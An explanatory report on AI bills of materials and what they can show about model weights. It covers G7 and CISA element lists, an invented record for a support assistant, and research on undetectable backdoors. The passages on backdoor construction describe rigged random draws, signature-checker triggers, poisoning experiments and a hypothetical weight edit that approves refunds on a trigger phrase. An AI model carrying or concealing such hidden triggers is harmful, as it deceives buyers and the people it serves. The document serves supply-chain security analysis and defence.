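# What AI bills of materials can and cannot show about opaque model weights

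## What an AI bill of materials records

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of the models, datasets, software and other components that make up an AI system. Buyers, operators and auditors use it to find out what they are running and where each part came from, usually by loading it into security tools. It grew out of the software bill of materials (SBOM), a similar list for ordinary software.

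### From software to models

Most programs include code that their makers did not write. A web shop may rely on a payment library, which in turn relies on an encryption library. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists each of these components with its name, version and producer, and records which components include which others. The current baseline is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with partner agencies abroad to replace a US list from 2021. It has nine data fields for the SBOM itself and eight for each component.

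SBOMs are mainly used to track flaws. When someone reports a flaw in version 2.3 of the encryption library, a firm can search its SBOMs for that name and version to see which products need a fix. CISA also wants recipients who do not find the faulty component on the list to be able to conclude that the flaw does not affect them. Both uses depend on the fact that, in ordinary software, all genuine copies of version 2.3 contain the same code and therefore the same flaws. A programmer with the source code can also find the faulty lines.

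A model is harder to inspect. A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and turns the result back into text. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. A training program, not a programmer, sets the weights by starting from arbitrary values and adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs fit the examples. At two bytes each, 7 billion weights fill about 14 gigabytes, and a person who opens the file sees only numbers. The code that runs the model is short and readable by comparison, but it explains very little of what the model will do.

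A backdoor in a model is behaviour hidden in the weights that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present, whereas a backdoor in a program is lines of code that a careful reviewer might spot. A customer-service model with a backdoor might answer properly for months, then send a customer to a fraudulent payment page when a message contains one odd phrase. One way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which the attacker places material in the training data so that the model learns the behaviour.

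People can compute a hash or a signature for a file without understanding its contents. A hash is a short value computed from a file that in practice changes whenever any bit of the file changes, so two people who compute the same hash can assume they have the same file. A signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a given key or identity vouched for exactly those bytes. An attestation is a signed statement about how someone made or tested an artefact, identified by its hash, such as "we ran this test on the file with this hash, and here is the score". The reliability of an attestation depends on the quality of the work behind it.

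### The seven clusters

The move from SBOMs to AIBOMs began in 2023, when CISA reasoned that AI is software and that AI models and the data they depend on therefore belong in SBOMs, as the Institute for Security and Technology recounts in *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries developed this idea in an outline, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by Germany's information security office, BSI. The outline led to a detailed list in May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. The group calls an AIBOM an "SBOM for AI". ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes such an inventory on its page *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) as a map of the supply chain, the deployed components and their dependencies,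 and expects the list to change as the technology does.

The list contains fifty elements in seven clusters.

*Metadata* (ten elements) describes the inventory itself: who wrote it, when, with which tool, in which format, and at what stage in the software's life. The author may be the company that built the system or somebody else. One element is the author's signature over the inventory, which shows that the list arrived as its author wrote it, but none of the fifty elements is a signature over the weights.

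The nine entries under *System Level Properties* describe the product as a whole: its name, version, producer, components and intended application, how data move between the components and to external services, and how the producer uses user data. If a chatbot searches the web, that connection belongs here.

The thirteen elements under *Models* describe each model in the system, and the ten under *Datasets Properties* describe the data behind it, including data for fine-tuning and evaluation. The most informative dataset element is provenance, which records who contributed to the dataset, whether they crawled the web or bought a licence, how they cleaned and labelled the material, and how they generated any synthetic part. Other elements record a hash of the dataset file, its licence, its statistics, and whether it contains personal or otherwise sensitive data.

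*Infrastructure* (two) lists the software needed to run the system and links to a separate inventory of the hardware. *Security Properties* (four) covers protective measures (such as access controls and input filters), any certificates, a contact policy for security reports, and a link to known vulnerabilities. *Key Performance Indicators* (two) has one element for operational figures such as uptime and one for security metrics, where the group's example is robustness against manipulation.

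That last element is the most obvious place in the list to record test results on how a model behaves under attack. The group doesn't prescribe a test or a way to report who ran it or on which file. Allan Friedman, who led CISA's SBOM work from 2021 to 2025, liked much of the list, but in Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* he calls many of the clusters "hard to measure or even hard to define" in a way that works across organisations.

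### The thirteen model fields

Seven of the thirteen fields in the Models cluster identify the model. The *name* is whatever the producer calls the model. The *identifier* is a look-up key for databases, typically a standard address for a software package. The *version* separates one release from the next, and the *timestamp* dates the latest update. The *producer* field can have several entries, because one company may have trained the original model and another adapted it. CISA wants exactly one producer for ordinary components. A reader needs the *hash algorithm* to compute and check the *hash value*.

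A producer can swap the model file without changing its name or version, but the new file will have a different hash. Some identifiers, such as those that contain a commit hash from a code repository, also tie the record to particular content. Two careful suppliers could still hash different things, because the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group gives as its example a hash of "the weights or model file or other model related artifacts". Large models are also often split across several files. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* (2026), a manual for one of the main inventory formats, uses the example of Qwen-7B, whose weights sit in eight files, and lists weight files as separate components. If the person filling in the record has no access to the file, as when a firm rents a model over the internet, they enter "unknown" for the hash.

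Five fields describe the model:

- *Description* holds the intended use, capabilities, known limitations, software dependencies and lineage. Lineage includes the base model, that is, the model from which another was made by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific dataset), merging, distillation or compression.
- *Properties* holds the architecture, the number of parameters and the settings that the developers chose for training.
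- *Input-output properties* covers the kinds of data the model takes and returns, how much text it can handle at once, and how the system prepares that text.
- *Training properties* names the training methods, from pre-training on bulk data to later rounds in which people rate the answers.
- *Licence* gives the terms of use, and whether the weights, architecture, data or training are open.

A recipient with the weight files can confirm some of this. They can easily count the parameters and can usually find the architecture in the files that accompany the weights. They mostly have to rely on the producer's account of the limitations and training methods.

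The remaining field, *external references*, links to research papers, public documentation, or the model card, a document in which the producer sets out a model's uses, limits and test scores. Other fields also rely on links. The group's own examples for training properties and licence are links, and the vulnerability element in the Security Properties cluster is only a link. A signature on the inventory covers the address of a linked page but not its contents, which can still change.

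### File formats and official standing

The two widely used file formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX, whose version 1.7 is Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025), records a model as a component of type "machine-learning-model" with a structured model card attached. It lists the base model as an ancestor under "pedigree". SPDX 3.0.1 records a model or AI system as an "AIPackage", with entries for details such as metrics and training settings. SPDX's *AI* profile requires exactly one declared licence and one concluded licence for each package.

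The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group calls the elements on its list "not mandatory" and creates no requirement or standard, although it notes that some countries' laws may already cover some of the same topics. The group considered an element for how autonomously a system acts, which would help a reader judge how much damage a compromised system could do. It decided against including one, partly because countries may deal with autonomy through safety rules. SPDX has an optional field for autonomy, according to ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, a set of developer notes. The group also says that an SBOM for AI "by itself is not sufficient" to increase security along the supply chain, and that users have to connect it to vulnerability scanners, security advisories and similar tools.

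The general SBOM baseline that CISA and its partners issued in July 2026 applies to all software, including AI, but adds no AI-specific fields. The G7 elements supplement it. The baseline mentions model cards and data cards as possibly useful and refers readers to the G7 document. It also allows an SBOM to exclude files that are not code, so on a literal reading, a supplier could meet the baseline without listing the weight files.

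### An invented record

The record below and the companies in it are invented. Tern Software sells a support assistant, TernDesk-7B, to online shops. It made the assistant by fine-tuning Larkfield-7B, a public base model with 7 billion parameters. The record and its hashes are shortened.

| Cluster and field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Metadata: author, date | Tern Software, 14 September 2026 |
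| Metadata: author signature | Present, over this record |
| System: intended application | Answering shoppers' questions about orders and refunds |
| Models: name, version | TernDesk-7B, 2.1 |
| Models: producers | Larkfield Lab (pre-training), Tern Software (fine-tuning) |
| Models: hash value, algorithm | 9f2c…41ab, SHA-256, over the single weight file |
| Models: description | English only; unreliable on legal questions; base model Larkfield-7B, version 1.0, hash 51c8…e07d |
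| Models: properties | Transformer (the usual design for language models), 7 billion parameters |
| Models: training properties | Fine-tuning on sample answers, then on pairs of answers that staff had ranked |
| Models: licence | Apache 2.0, open weights |
| Models: external references | Link to Tern's model card |
| Datasets: name, hash | Support-Chats-2025, 48,000 conversations, 77d0…b3c9 |
| Datasets: provenance | Tern's help desk, 2023 to 2025; an outside contractor did the labelling |
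| Datasets: base model's training data | Unknown to the author |
| Security: controls | Filters on input and output |
| Security: vulnerability referencing | Link to Tern's security page |
| Indicators: security metrics | Withstood 480 of 500 attempts to talk it out of its instructions (Tern's own test) |

The sample in CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* describes a made-up text-to-speech model and lists its ancestor, a training dataset, an error rate and limitations. It has no hash for the model or the dataset, presumably to keep it short, so the record is fuller than the sample in that respect.

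A shop that buys TernDesk-7B can run SHA-256 over the weight file and compare the result with the listed hash, 9f2c…41ab. If they match, the shop has the file that Tern listed. If researchers later report a problem in version 1.0 of Larkfield-7B, the shop can search its inventories for that name, or better, for the hash 51c8…e07d, and find that one of its products is derived from that model. The shop would need to test the product to learn whether the problem survived fine-tuning. When Tern releases version 2.2, the weight file will have a new hash even if only one weight has changed, and the old record will not describe the new file. This is why CISA wants a new SBOM with every release.

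Other lines are less useful to the shop. The test score is a self-declaration, meaning that the supplier made the claim about its own product and no independent party has checked it. The shop also does not know what the 500 attempts were. The base model's training data are listed as unknown, which is still useful to record. CISA wants authors to distinguish what they do not know from what they are withholding, because buyers can learn something about both the software and the author from the difference.

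Critics hold that a record like Tern's describes a model's packaging but omits its learned behaviour, hidden backdoors and capabilities. They also argue that lists suppliers write about themselves reward suppliers for paperwork. Proponents reply that nobody can usefully sign, attest to or test a model without first identifying it, so those controls depend on the inventory. The two sides disagree about how much of a buyer's security comes from the list and how much from the checks that other people attach to it.

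## The case that component lists miss what a model has learned

The critics' argument starts from ordinary software and runs in four steps:

1. The name and version of a software component lead to one known body of code, and to the flaws that people have published about it.
2. A buyer can therefore use a list of components to work out which published flaws affect a product and which do not.
3. The name, version and hash of a model lead to one file of weights, but nobody can read from that file, or look up elsewhere, everything the model has learned to do.
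4. So even a complete and honest record of a model gives a buyer no reason to conclude that the model has no backdoor.

This problem can arise even when suppliers are honest. Tern Software could fill in every field truthfully and still ship a model with a backdoor that an outsider had planted without its knowledge.

Some people reject the third step. *TAIBOM* (2025), a proposal for a more trustworthy kind of AI inventory, reports their view that AI is just another category of software that existing SBOM rules can handle, but disagrees with it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also sides with the critics on this point, describing weights as components "whose behavior cannot be fully characterized by version numbers".

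### What a buyer can infer from a missing component

CISA wants SBOM recipients to be able to conclude that a flaw doesn't affect them if the flawed component isn't on the list. That conclusion holds only if the list is complete, down to the components of components, the flaw belongs to a named component, and somebody has found and reported it. CISA's baseline doesn't cover checks on accuracy and completeness, but it points recipients to binary analysis tools, which can find code that the SBOM's author left off. A sceptical recipient can therefore test whether the list is complete.

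A backdoor in a model isn't a component, so it has no name to search for. In TernDesk-7B, it would consist of particular values among the same 7 billion weights the model uses to answer questions about refunds. Even if Tern listed every model, dataset and library in TernDesk-7B, the list would have no entry for a backdoor, whether or not the model contained one.

An SBOM doesn't reveal an unreported backdoor in a payment library either, since CISA's inference covers only flaws that somebody has reported. Software and models differ more after a flaw is discovered. With ordinary software, the name and version are then enough to identify the affected products. But suppose researchers find a batch of web pages that taught several models to send shoppers to a fraudulent payment page. Tern's record lists the training data of Larkfield-7B as unknown, so the shop can't conclude anything. Even if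 the record listed those pages, the base model might not have learned the behaviour from them, so the shop would have a reason to test the model but still wouldn't know whether it was affected.

### Two records that differ only in the hash

Suppose Tern trains version 2.1 of TernDesk-7B as its record describes and gets the file with the hash 9f2c…41ab. A bribed employee then makes a second file, with the weights altered so that the assistant approves any refund request containing the words "as per the autumn leaflet". Nobody else at Tern knows. The record for the second file has the same name, version, producers, licence, datasets and training description, and differs only in its hash, say e8b0…5f16.

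The test score can match too. If none of Tern's 500 attempts to manipulate the assistant included the phrase, the altered model could withstand the same 480.

A shop that receives the second file and record will find that the hash matches, but it won't learn that an honest version exists or that it received a different one.

Seeing both records would help the shop little. It would learn that the two files differ, but it would expect that even from two honest training runs, because training uses random numbers. The hashes don't show how many weights differ or what effect the difference has. The comparison is useful only if someone the shop trusts has vouched for 9f2c…41ab as the output of the honest run, and then the shop is relying on that person's work.

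A defender of inventories could fairly object that the second record contains an error, since its training description omits the employee's change. An example in which every line is true would be better.

### What Trail of Bits told the US Army

In 2024 the US Army office that buys intelligence and electronic warfare systems asked industry how to build tools that produce AIBOMs automatically. Brown, Travers and Khlaaf, engineers at a security firm, supported the idea in *Trail of Bits's Response to PEO IEW&S Automated AIBOM RFI* but warned against treating AI systems as "specialized software components". They wrote that an AIBOM could not provide a complete security audit because a fixed document cannot capture several aspects of training and use.

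Their first example is the order of the training data. A training program adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples, so the same examples in a different order produce different weights, and an attacker who controls the order may be able to use it for data poisoning. Changing the order during training would not change the hash of Tern's 48,000 conversations, 77d0…b3c9, so every line of the record could be true even if the model were bad.

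They give several more:

- An attacker who controls part of a running model can load malicious weights into it, after everyone has finished checking the file.
- Quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory, gives an attacker an opening for a backdoor.
- Some models come with custom code, which is another place to put malicious instructions.
- An AIBOM can't establish which model produced a particular answer, and the Army's version did not cover models that a firm rents over the internet.

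Most of these are gaps in the Army's proposed record, and better records could close them. A training log could include the order of the data, and a quantised file could have its own entry and hash. Brown and colleagues ask for extra fields, including a way to follow the data through each transformation so that auditors can detect ordering attacks. Swapping the weights at run time is harder to deal with because no document written beforehand can rule it out, but someone can also change ordinary software after installation. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that SBOMs have many of the same shortcomings. They regard AIBOMs as an important part of AI security that needs to be combined with other techniques, such as signing and integrity checks.

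The lack of a suitable vulnerability database may matter more than the gaps in the record itself. People who use SBOMs can match a component against public databases of software flaws. The Trail of Bits engineers judged the existing databases for AI models unsatisfactory, because they collect incidents and don't enforce a strong definition of an AI vulnerability. A tool that read Tern's record would therefore have little to match it against. The engineers estimated that creating AIBOM tools would cost $2 million to $4 million, and that a suitable database would cost about the same. Trail of Bits sells security audits and builds tools of this kind, so it had some commercial interest in the answer, though its list of complementary measures includes plain hashes.

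Trail of Bits makes a stronger claim in its public summary, *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools*. It describes "sleeper agents", which are language models that behave well until a trigger appears, and the poisoning of web-scale datasets as attacks that would be difficult or impossible to detect, but it gives no argument for this. Much of the case against inventories depends on whether detection is difficult or impossible.

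### Missing fields and impossible fields

Critics tend to conflate the claim that today's inventories omit behaviour, which someone could fix by adding fields, with the stronger claim that no feasible field could reveal a hidden behaviour.

Uri Feldman of the security company Pillar mostly makes the contingent claim. He writes in *Not All AI BOMs Are Created Equal* (2025) that knowing which models a firm runs "tells you almost nothing about what they can do when compromised". He recommends instead scanning code repositories and filtering a running system's inputs and outputs, both of which Pillar sells as services. His main example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. The same attack that makes a chatbot say something embarrassing could make an agent with database access delete customer records, and an inventory line such as "AI-powered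 data analyst, deployed Q2" doesn't distinguish the two.

That is a valid criticism of sparse inventories. But the agent's permissions are in the code, where a supplier could read and record them, and the G7 list already includes data flows and connections to external services. Scanning the repository for those permissions would also miss the autumn-leaflet backdoor.

Decent evidence supports the contingent claim. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined about 97,500 AIBOMs generated for public models and found that technical limitations, intended use and safety-risk assessments were often missing or thin. Filling these in would help with known problems. For example, the schema in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) includes a "Known Errors and Biases" field for limitations that someone has documented. *AIBoMGen* (2026) objects that such entries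 rely on the developer's honesty, but even an honest developer cannot report a backdoor they don't know about.

The attacker won't disclose the backdoor and the honest developer can't, but someone could still test the weights and record the result in a field. To show that no field could reveal a backdoor, even in principle, a critic has to show that no such test can work. Cryptographers have proved something close to this for certain models.

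### Backdoors that provably escape detection

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier that sorts loan applications into approvals and refusals. The bank checks the classifier on past applications and finds it accurate. But the firm has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits, and it sells this service to applicants.

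Their definition involves two algorithms. One trains a backdoored classifier and produces a key. The other takes any input and the key, and returns a nearby input that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. ("Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which excludes trying every possible key.)

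How hard this is depends on what the examiner can see. A black-box examiner, such as a customer who rents a model, can only submit inputs and see the answers. For this case the construction uses digital signatures and works on any classifier. The attacker adds a small signature checker alongside the original model and treats each input as a message followed by some spare bits. If the spare bits are a valid signature of the message, the checker changes the answer. On every other input the model behaves as before. Only the holder of the secret key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else can feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered models differ.

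The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which most cryptographers accept. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Someone who opened the file might notice the signature checker, since it isn't hidden. They would know something was wrong but still couldn't trigger the backdoor.

A white-box examiner has the architecture, all the weights and the training data, which is more than the buyer of an open model usually gets. Goldwasser and colleagues managed to hide a backdoor from this examiner too, but only in two simple types of network. One is the random Fourier features model, which computes

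h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos( 2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ) ) )

Here x is the input, such as a loan application written as a list of numbers. The training program draws the vectors gᵢ and the shifts bᵢ at random and never changes them. It learns only the weights wᵢ. The answer is yes if the sum is positive and no if it is negative.

The attacker runs the honest training program on the honest data but rigs the random draw, so that every vector gᵢ has a dot product with a secret vector k that is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5 or −3.5. Adding k to the input then shifts every cosine by half a cycle, plus some whole cycles that make no difference. The half-cycle shift flips the sign of every term, and therefore of the sum, which turns a refusal into an approval.

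Without k, the rigged vectors look like ordinary random ones. Telling them apart would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem at least as hard as finding short vectors in lattices, which are high-dimensional grids of points. Much of the cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers relies on that difficulty. The other construction covers networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. There the random weights vary slightly more along one secret direction, and detecting this would require solving sparse PCA, which researchers also believe is intractable.

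For networks like these, even if a supplier published a perfect inventory, including the code, the data, the weights and the random numbers, an efficient examiner could not tell whether the model had a backdoor.

Even here the principled claim has a gap, because the theorems limit what people can find by examining a finished model but don't necessarily limit every possible record. A client could choose the random numbers itself and demand a mathematical proof that the supplier ran the agreed training program with them. The attacker would then have nothing to rig, so a record backed by such a proof would exclude this backdoor without anyone having to detect it. The 2022 paper discusses this option but notes that the proof takes the supplier considerably more work than the training alone. It also notes that the method suits a supplier who only provides computing power, because a client who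 also needs the supplier's expertise can't specify the whole program in advance.

### How far the theorems reach

Unlike a random Fourier features model, TernDesk-7B generates text and has many layers, all of which its makers trained. The 2022 paper calls its white-box result a proof of concept and leaves open whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

Their Fourier construction also has a weakness. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the backdoor.

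Bogdanov and colleagues repair this and extend the white-box result to deep networks, subject to three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

The attacker only has to rig the random draw for the first layer. The guarantee is stronger than in 2022, because even an examiner with unlimited computing power could barely do better than guessing. The backdoor also has a different effect, which is that its owner can add a secret vector to any input and hardly change the output. This could help an attacker get an altered item past a system meant to detect the change. Ordinary language models don't meet the first condition, because their first layer is trained.

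Two other papers come closer to the models that people use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) claim a white-box result for pre-trained image classifiers, assuming that sparse PCA is hard. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but only if honest developers also obfuscate their finished models, scrambling them cryptographically so that nobody can follow how they work. Bogdanov and colleagues describe such constructions as far from practical.

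None of this proves that an attacker can hide a backdoor from someone who holds the weights of a normal language model. For those models, the white-box version of the principled claim is a reasonable suspicion. The black-box theorem supports the critics more strongly, because it should be possible to add a signature checker to almost any model. The theorem is formally about classifiers, but it gives good reason to doubt that testing alone could ever show that a rented chatbot has no backdoor.

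The theorems also count against the critics' own remedies. The proofs apply to any efficient algorithm used to examine the weights, including every commercial scanner and every test that a laboratory could feasibly run. A critic who cites the theorems to dismiss inventories therefore can't recommend scanning the weights as the answer. The theorems give no reason to prefer a scanner to a list in the cases they cover, and how well scanners work in other cases is an empirical question.

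The attacker's means of access also matters. Tern's outside contractor labels the training conversations and never touches the weights. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker in that position cannot install a trigger rule that defenders have no feasible way to reconstruct. The model learns the rule from poisoned examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's model won't learn it either and the backdoor won't work.

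Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of sixteen numbers as inputs. In the easy version, a sequence was a trigger if the number at one secret position was large. In the hard version, the rule combined all sixteen numbers using secret multipliers. The results below are for poisoned data with 10,000 triggers.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's model: accuracy on new inputs | Defender's model: accuracy on new inputs |
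|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| All sixteen numbers, secret multipliers | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent. On the hard rule, the attackers' models scored 82 to 87 per cent on their training examples, many of which they had memorised, but could not apply the rule to new ones. Kaneko also tried three attacks from earlier research, whose triggers are sentence structures, writing styles and patterns of words. In each case, the defender's average accuracy was within two percentage points of the attacker's.

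This is encouraging, but the defender in these experiments starts with labelled examples of the trigger, which in practice might come from an investigation after an attack. The shop has just bought TernDesk-7B, so it has no examples and doesn't know whether there is a trigger to find. Kaneko says explicitly that the result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting a backdoor. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who can edit the weights directly, such as the bribed employee.

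### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces a defence that works, under certain conditions, even against undetectable backdoors, and compares it to washing your hands without first checking them for germs.

They illustrate the idea with a faulty adding program that gives wrong answers on 15 per cent of inputs. To add x and y reliably, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, so that u cancels out. Each request is effectively random, so all three answers are right more than half the time. The user repeats this with new values of u and takes the most common final answer, which is almost certainly correct. Nobody has to work out which inputs the program gets wrong.

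A similar trick works for a model whose correct answers lie close to a linear function, such as a price estimate that is roughly a weighted sum of a house's features. A buyer worried about a particular input picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with it, runs the model on those two, and extends the line to get an answer for the suspicious input without ever submitting it. The random inputs will mostly avoid the backdoor, because a model that gave bad answers on more than a small share of inputs would fail an ordinary accuracy test. Repeating the process and taking the median corrects for the occasional bad line. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of features, but in the basic version the model's ordinary errors are magnified roughly in proportion to the number of features.

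The 2022 paper proposed a simpler remedy, which averages the model's answers over slightly noisy copies of the input. The buyer must know roughly how much the trigger changes an input for this to work. The 2024 paper adds that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers for every input near a chosen one, including all the noisy copies. Its own method avoids this by querying the model on inputs that are usually far from the chosen one.

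The proofs apply only when the correct answers follow a simple pattern, meaning they are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real-world models in future. A support assistant looks like a hard case because nobody has a formula for the right reply to an angry shopper, and there is no obvious way to calculate it from the replies to two random messages.

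If someone finds a version for language models, buyers could apply it to any model they can query, whether or not the supplier has listed its parts. An inventory could record that the supplier had already applied it, but buyers would have to decide whether to believe the entry.

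## The case that self-declared inventories reward paperwork

Tern Software writes the record for TernDesk-7B itself, so a shop that buys the assistant has to take much of it on trust. Critics call the likely result compliance theatre. People often use the phrase as an insult, but it can also stand for a claim that evidence could support or refute:

- Suppliers put their effort into filling in fields.
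- Nobody checks whether the entries are true.
- The buyer's risk of ending up with a bad model stays the same.

The criticism holds only if all of this is true. If filling in the record reminds Tern of a forgotten dataset, risk may fall even though nobody checks the result. The claim about risk is also the hardest to test, because that would require comparing incidents among buyers who receive AIBOMs with incidents among buyers who don't. Most of the evidence critics can cite is about the fields.

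### What 97,940 generated records contain

The largest body of such evidence comes from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, drawn from 2,942,466 public model records. For each model, the researchers ran a free generator from the security group OWASP, which reads the model's public page and settings and writes a CycloneDX record.

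The generator also scores each record out of 100. It divides the fields into five categories, gives each category a weight W, and computes

score = P × Σ W × (fields present ÷ fields in the category)

The factor P is a penalty. A record loses 10 per cent for two or three missing "critical" fields, 20 per cent for four or more, and another 5 per cent for five or more missing "important" ones. The average score was 54.31. The weights and the category averages show where the points came from:

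| Category | Weight | Average share of fields present | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.0 |
| Basic component information | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |
| Total before penalties | 100 | | 57.0 |

The final average is about 5 per cent below 57, which is what one would expect if most records incurred only the smallest penalty.

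About 51 of the 57 points come from outside the model card category, which contains the most information about a model's limits and risks. Every record gets the 20 points for required fields, which give the file's format, the format's version, a serial number and the record's version. These fields describe the inventory, so they would be the same for a model with a backdoor. The lowest score for any record was 46.6.

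The best score was 68.7, which 269 models reached. Many of them were repackaged or compressed copies of well-known models such as Llama and Gemma, so a copy uploaded by a third party can score as high as any model on the site.

The description field is the clearest example of a field that is filled in but almost never contains useful information. It was present in 99.99 per cent of the records, but only 211 records, or 0.22 per cent, had a meaningful description instead of placeholder text. Technical limitations appeared in 16.74 per cent of records and a safety-risk assessment in 9.76 per cent. The field-by-field count omits the base model and the hash of the weights, the two entries a shop would most need to trace a problem.

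Some of the gaps probably come from the generator. For instance, none of the 97,940 records included intended use, and it is hard to believe that no publisher had written about it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the generator extracts information may affect which fields appear.

The study also measures documentation rather than honesty. The generator reads a publisher's public page and cannot check whether the information is true, so an invented dataset earns the same credit as a real one. The study provides no evidence that suppliers pad records to impress buyers, since the researchers generated the records themselves. It does show that a supplier could satisfy a customer who asked only for "an AIBOM" by running a free tool and handing over a valid file with a placeholder for a description.

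A full record may be a sign of a careful publisher even if nobody has checked it, so a buyer could use it as a rough guide. Among models whose pages cited both a research paper and a dataset, 49 per cent of the records mentioned technical limitations, compared with 7 per cent among those whose pages cited neither. Full records would become a less reliable guide if buyers began to reward them, because careless publishers would then have a reason to fill in the fields too.

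### What the author's signature covers

The author's signature shows where an inventory came from but not whether it is accurate, and CISA does not include accuracy or completeness in the minimum elements. If Tern signed a record that named the wrong base model, the signature would still verify.

The agencies are nevertheless fairly optimistic about accuracy. The 2021 list had a section on accommodating mistakes, because SBOMs were new and often wrong. In the 2026 version, the agencies replaced it with a request that authors correct errors promptly, reasoning that tools have improved enough for recipients to expect accurate data. They add that organisations may consider errors when judging risk.

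That optimism makes sense for ordinary software, where a tool can find many of the libraries by examining the program. It makes less sense for the fields specific to AI, because a tool can't identify Tern's help-desk conversations or labelling contractor by examining 7 billion weights. It has to copy whatever Tern wrote about them.

### The Army and the budget office

Two decisions by the US government look like official support for the critics, but neither fits their argument very well.

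The Army once wanted AIBOMs from its contractors. Young Bang, a senior acquisition official, called the idea "critical" while acknowledging industry's concerns, according to Breaking Defense. On 22 April 2024 he told reporters that the Army would work on an "AI summary card" instead. *Army may swap AI bill of materials for simpler baseball cards* (Demarest, 2024) reports that at this briefing he compared the card to a baseball card, with a few facts about an algorithm and its intended use. By September the Army had not revived the AIBOM plan and had made no formal AIBOM policy, according to Federal News Network's *Army set to require SBOMs for new software by early next year* (2024), though it still favoured inventories for ordinary software.

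Vendors objected that an AIBOM would expose their intellectual property. AFCEA, a military communications association, published remarks in which Bang conceded that a buyer might get "the ingredients to potentially backward engineer their algorithm". He said the Army only wanted to manage security risks. The vendors' objection suggests that a detailed AIBOM would have contained real information, since they would have had little reason to fear an uninformative one. The replacement is closer to what critics of paperwork dislike, because it is shorter and suppliers can fill it in with less risk to their intellectual property.

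The budget office's decision concerned ordinary software. A 2022 policy required companies that sold software to federal agencies to attest that they followed certain secure development practices. The office's director rescinded the policy on 23 January 2026 in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). He called its procedures "unproven and burdensome" and wrote that they "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He also objected that they kept agencies from developing their own requirements and overlooked insecure hardware.

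This is the compliance-theatre argument almost word for word, but Vought's memo gives no figures for costs or incidents. It still requires agencies to keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware. It makes supplier paperwork optional, so agencies may keep using the attestation form and may write contracts that require a supplier to provide a current SBOM on request.

Lipner writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that SAFECode, an industry group he directs, did not find the attestation "especially burdensome". The group's main complaint was that the form covered only some of the practices in the underlying government framework. Lipner thinks almost any company with a mature security programme would meet the framework anyway. If he is right, the form added little work for careful companies. But a careless company could also sign it, unless an agency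 was prepared to check.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Bynum, 2026), offered in the US House in June, would bar the Department of Defense from buying AI unless the contractor submitted an AIBOM and could deliver an updated one within 48 hours of a request. The list of required entries runs to several pages and includes the origin, lineage, licence and an integrity reference for every model. The amendment has no provision for checking whether the entries are true, so if Congress adopted it as drafted, the department would have to arrange the checks itself.

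### Which entries an outsider can check

Whether anyone *could* check depends on the entry, and also on whether the buyer has the weight file or only rents the model over the internet. For Tern's record it looks like this:

| Entry | Buyer with the weight file | Buyer who rents the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Yes, by recomputing it | No |
| Architecture and size | Yes, from the weights and settings files | Hardly at all |
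| Base model | Usually, with a statistical test | Often, with a weaker test |
| Dataset | The file's identity, if Tern provides it; not its use in training | The same |
| Test score | Yes, by repeating the test | Yes, by repeating the test |
| Absence of a backdoor | No | No |

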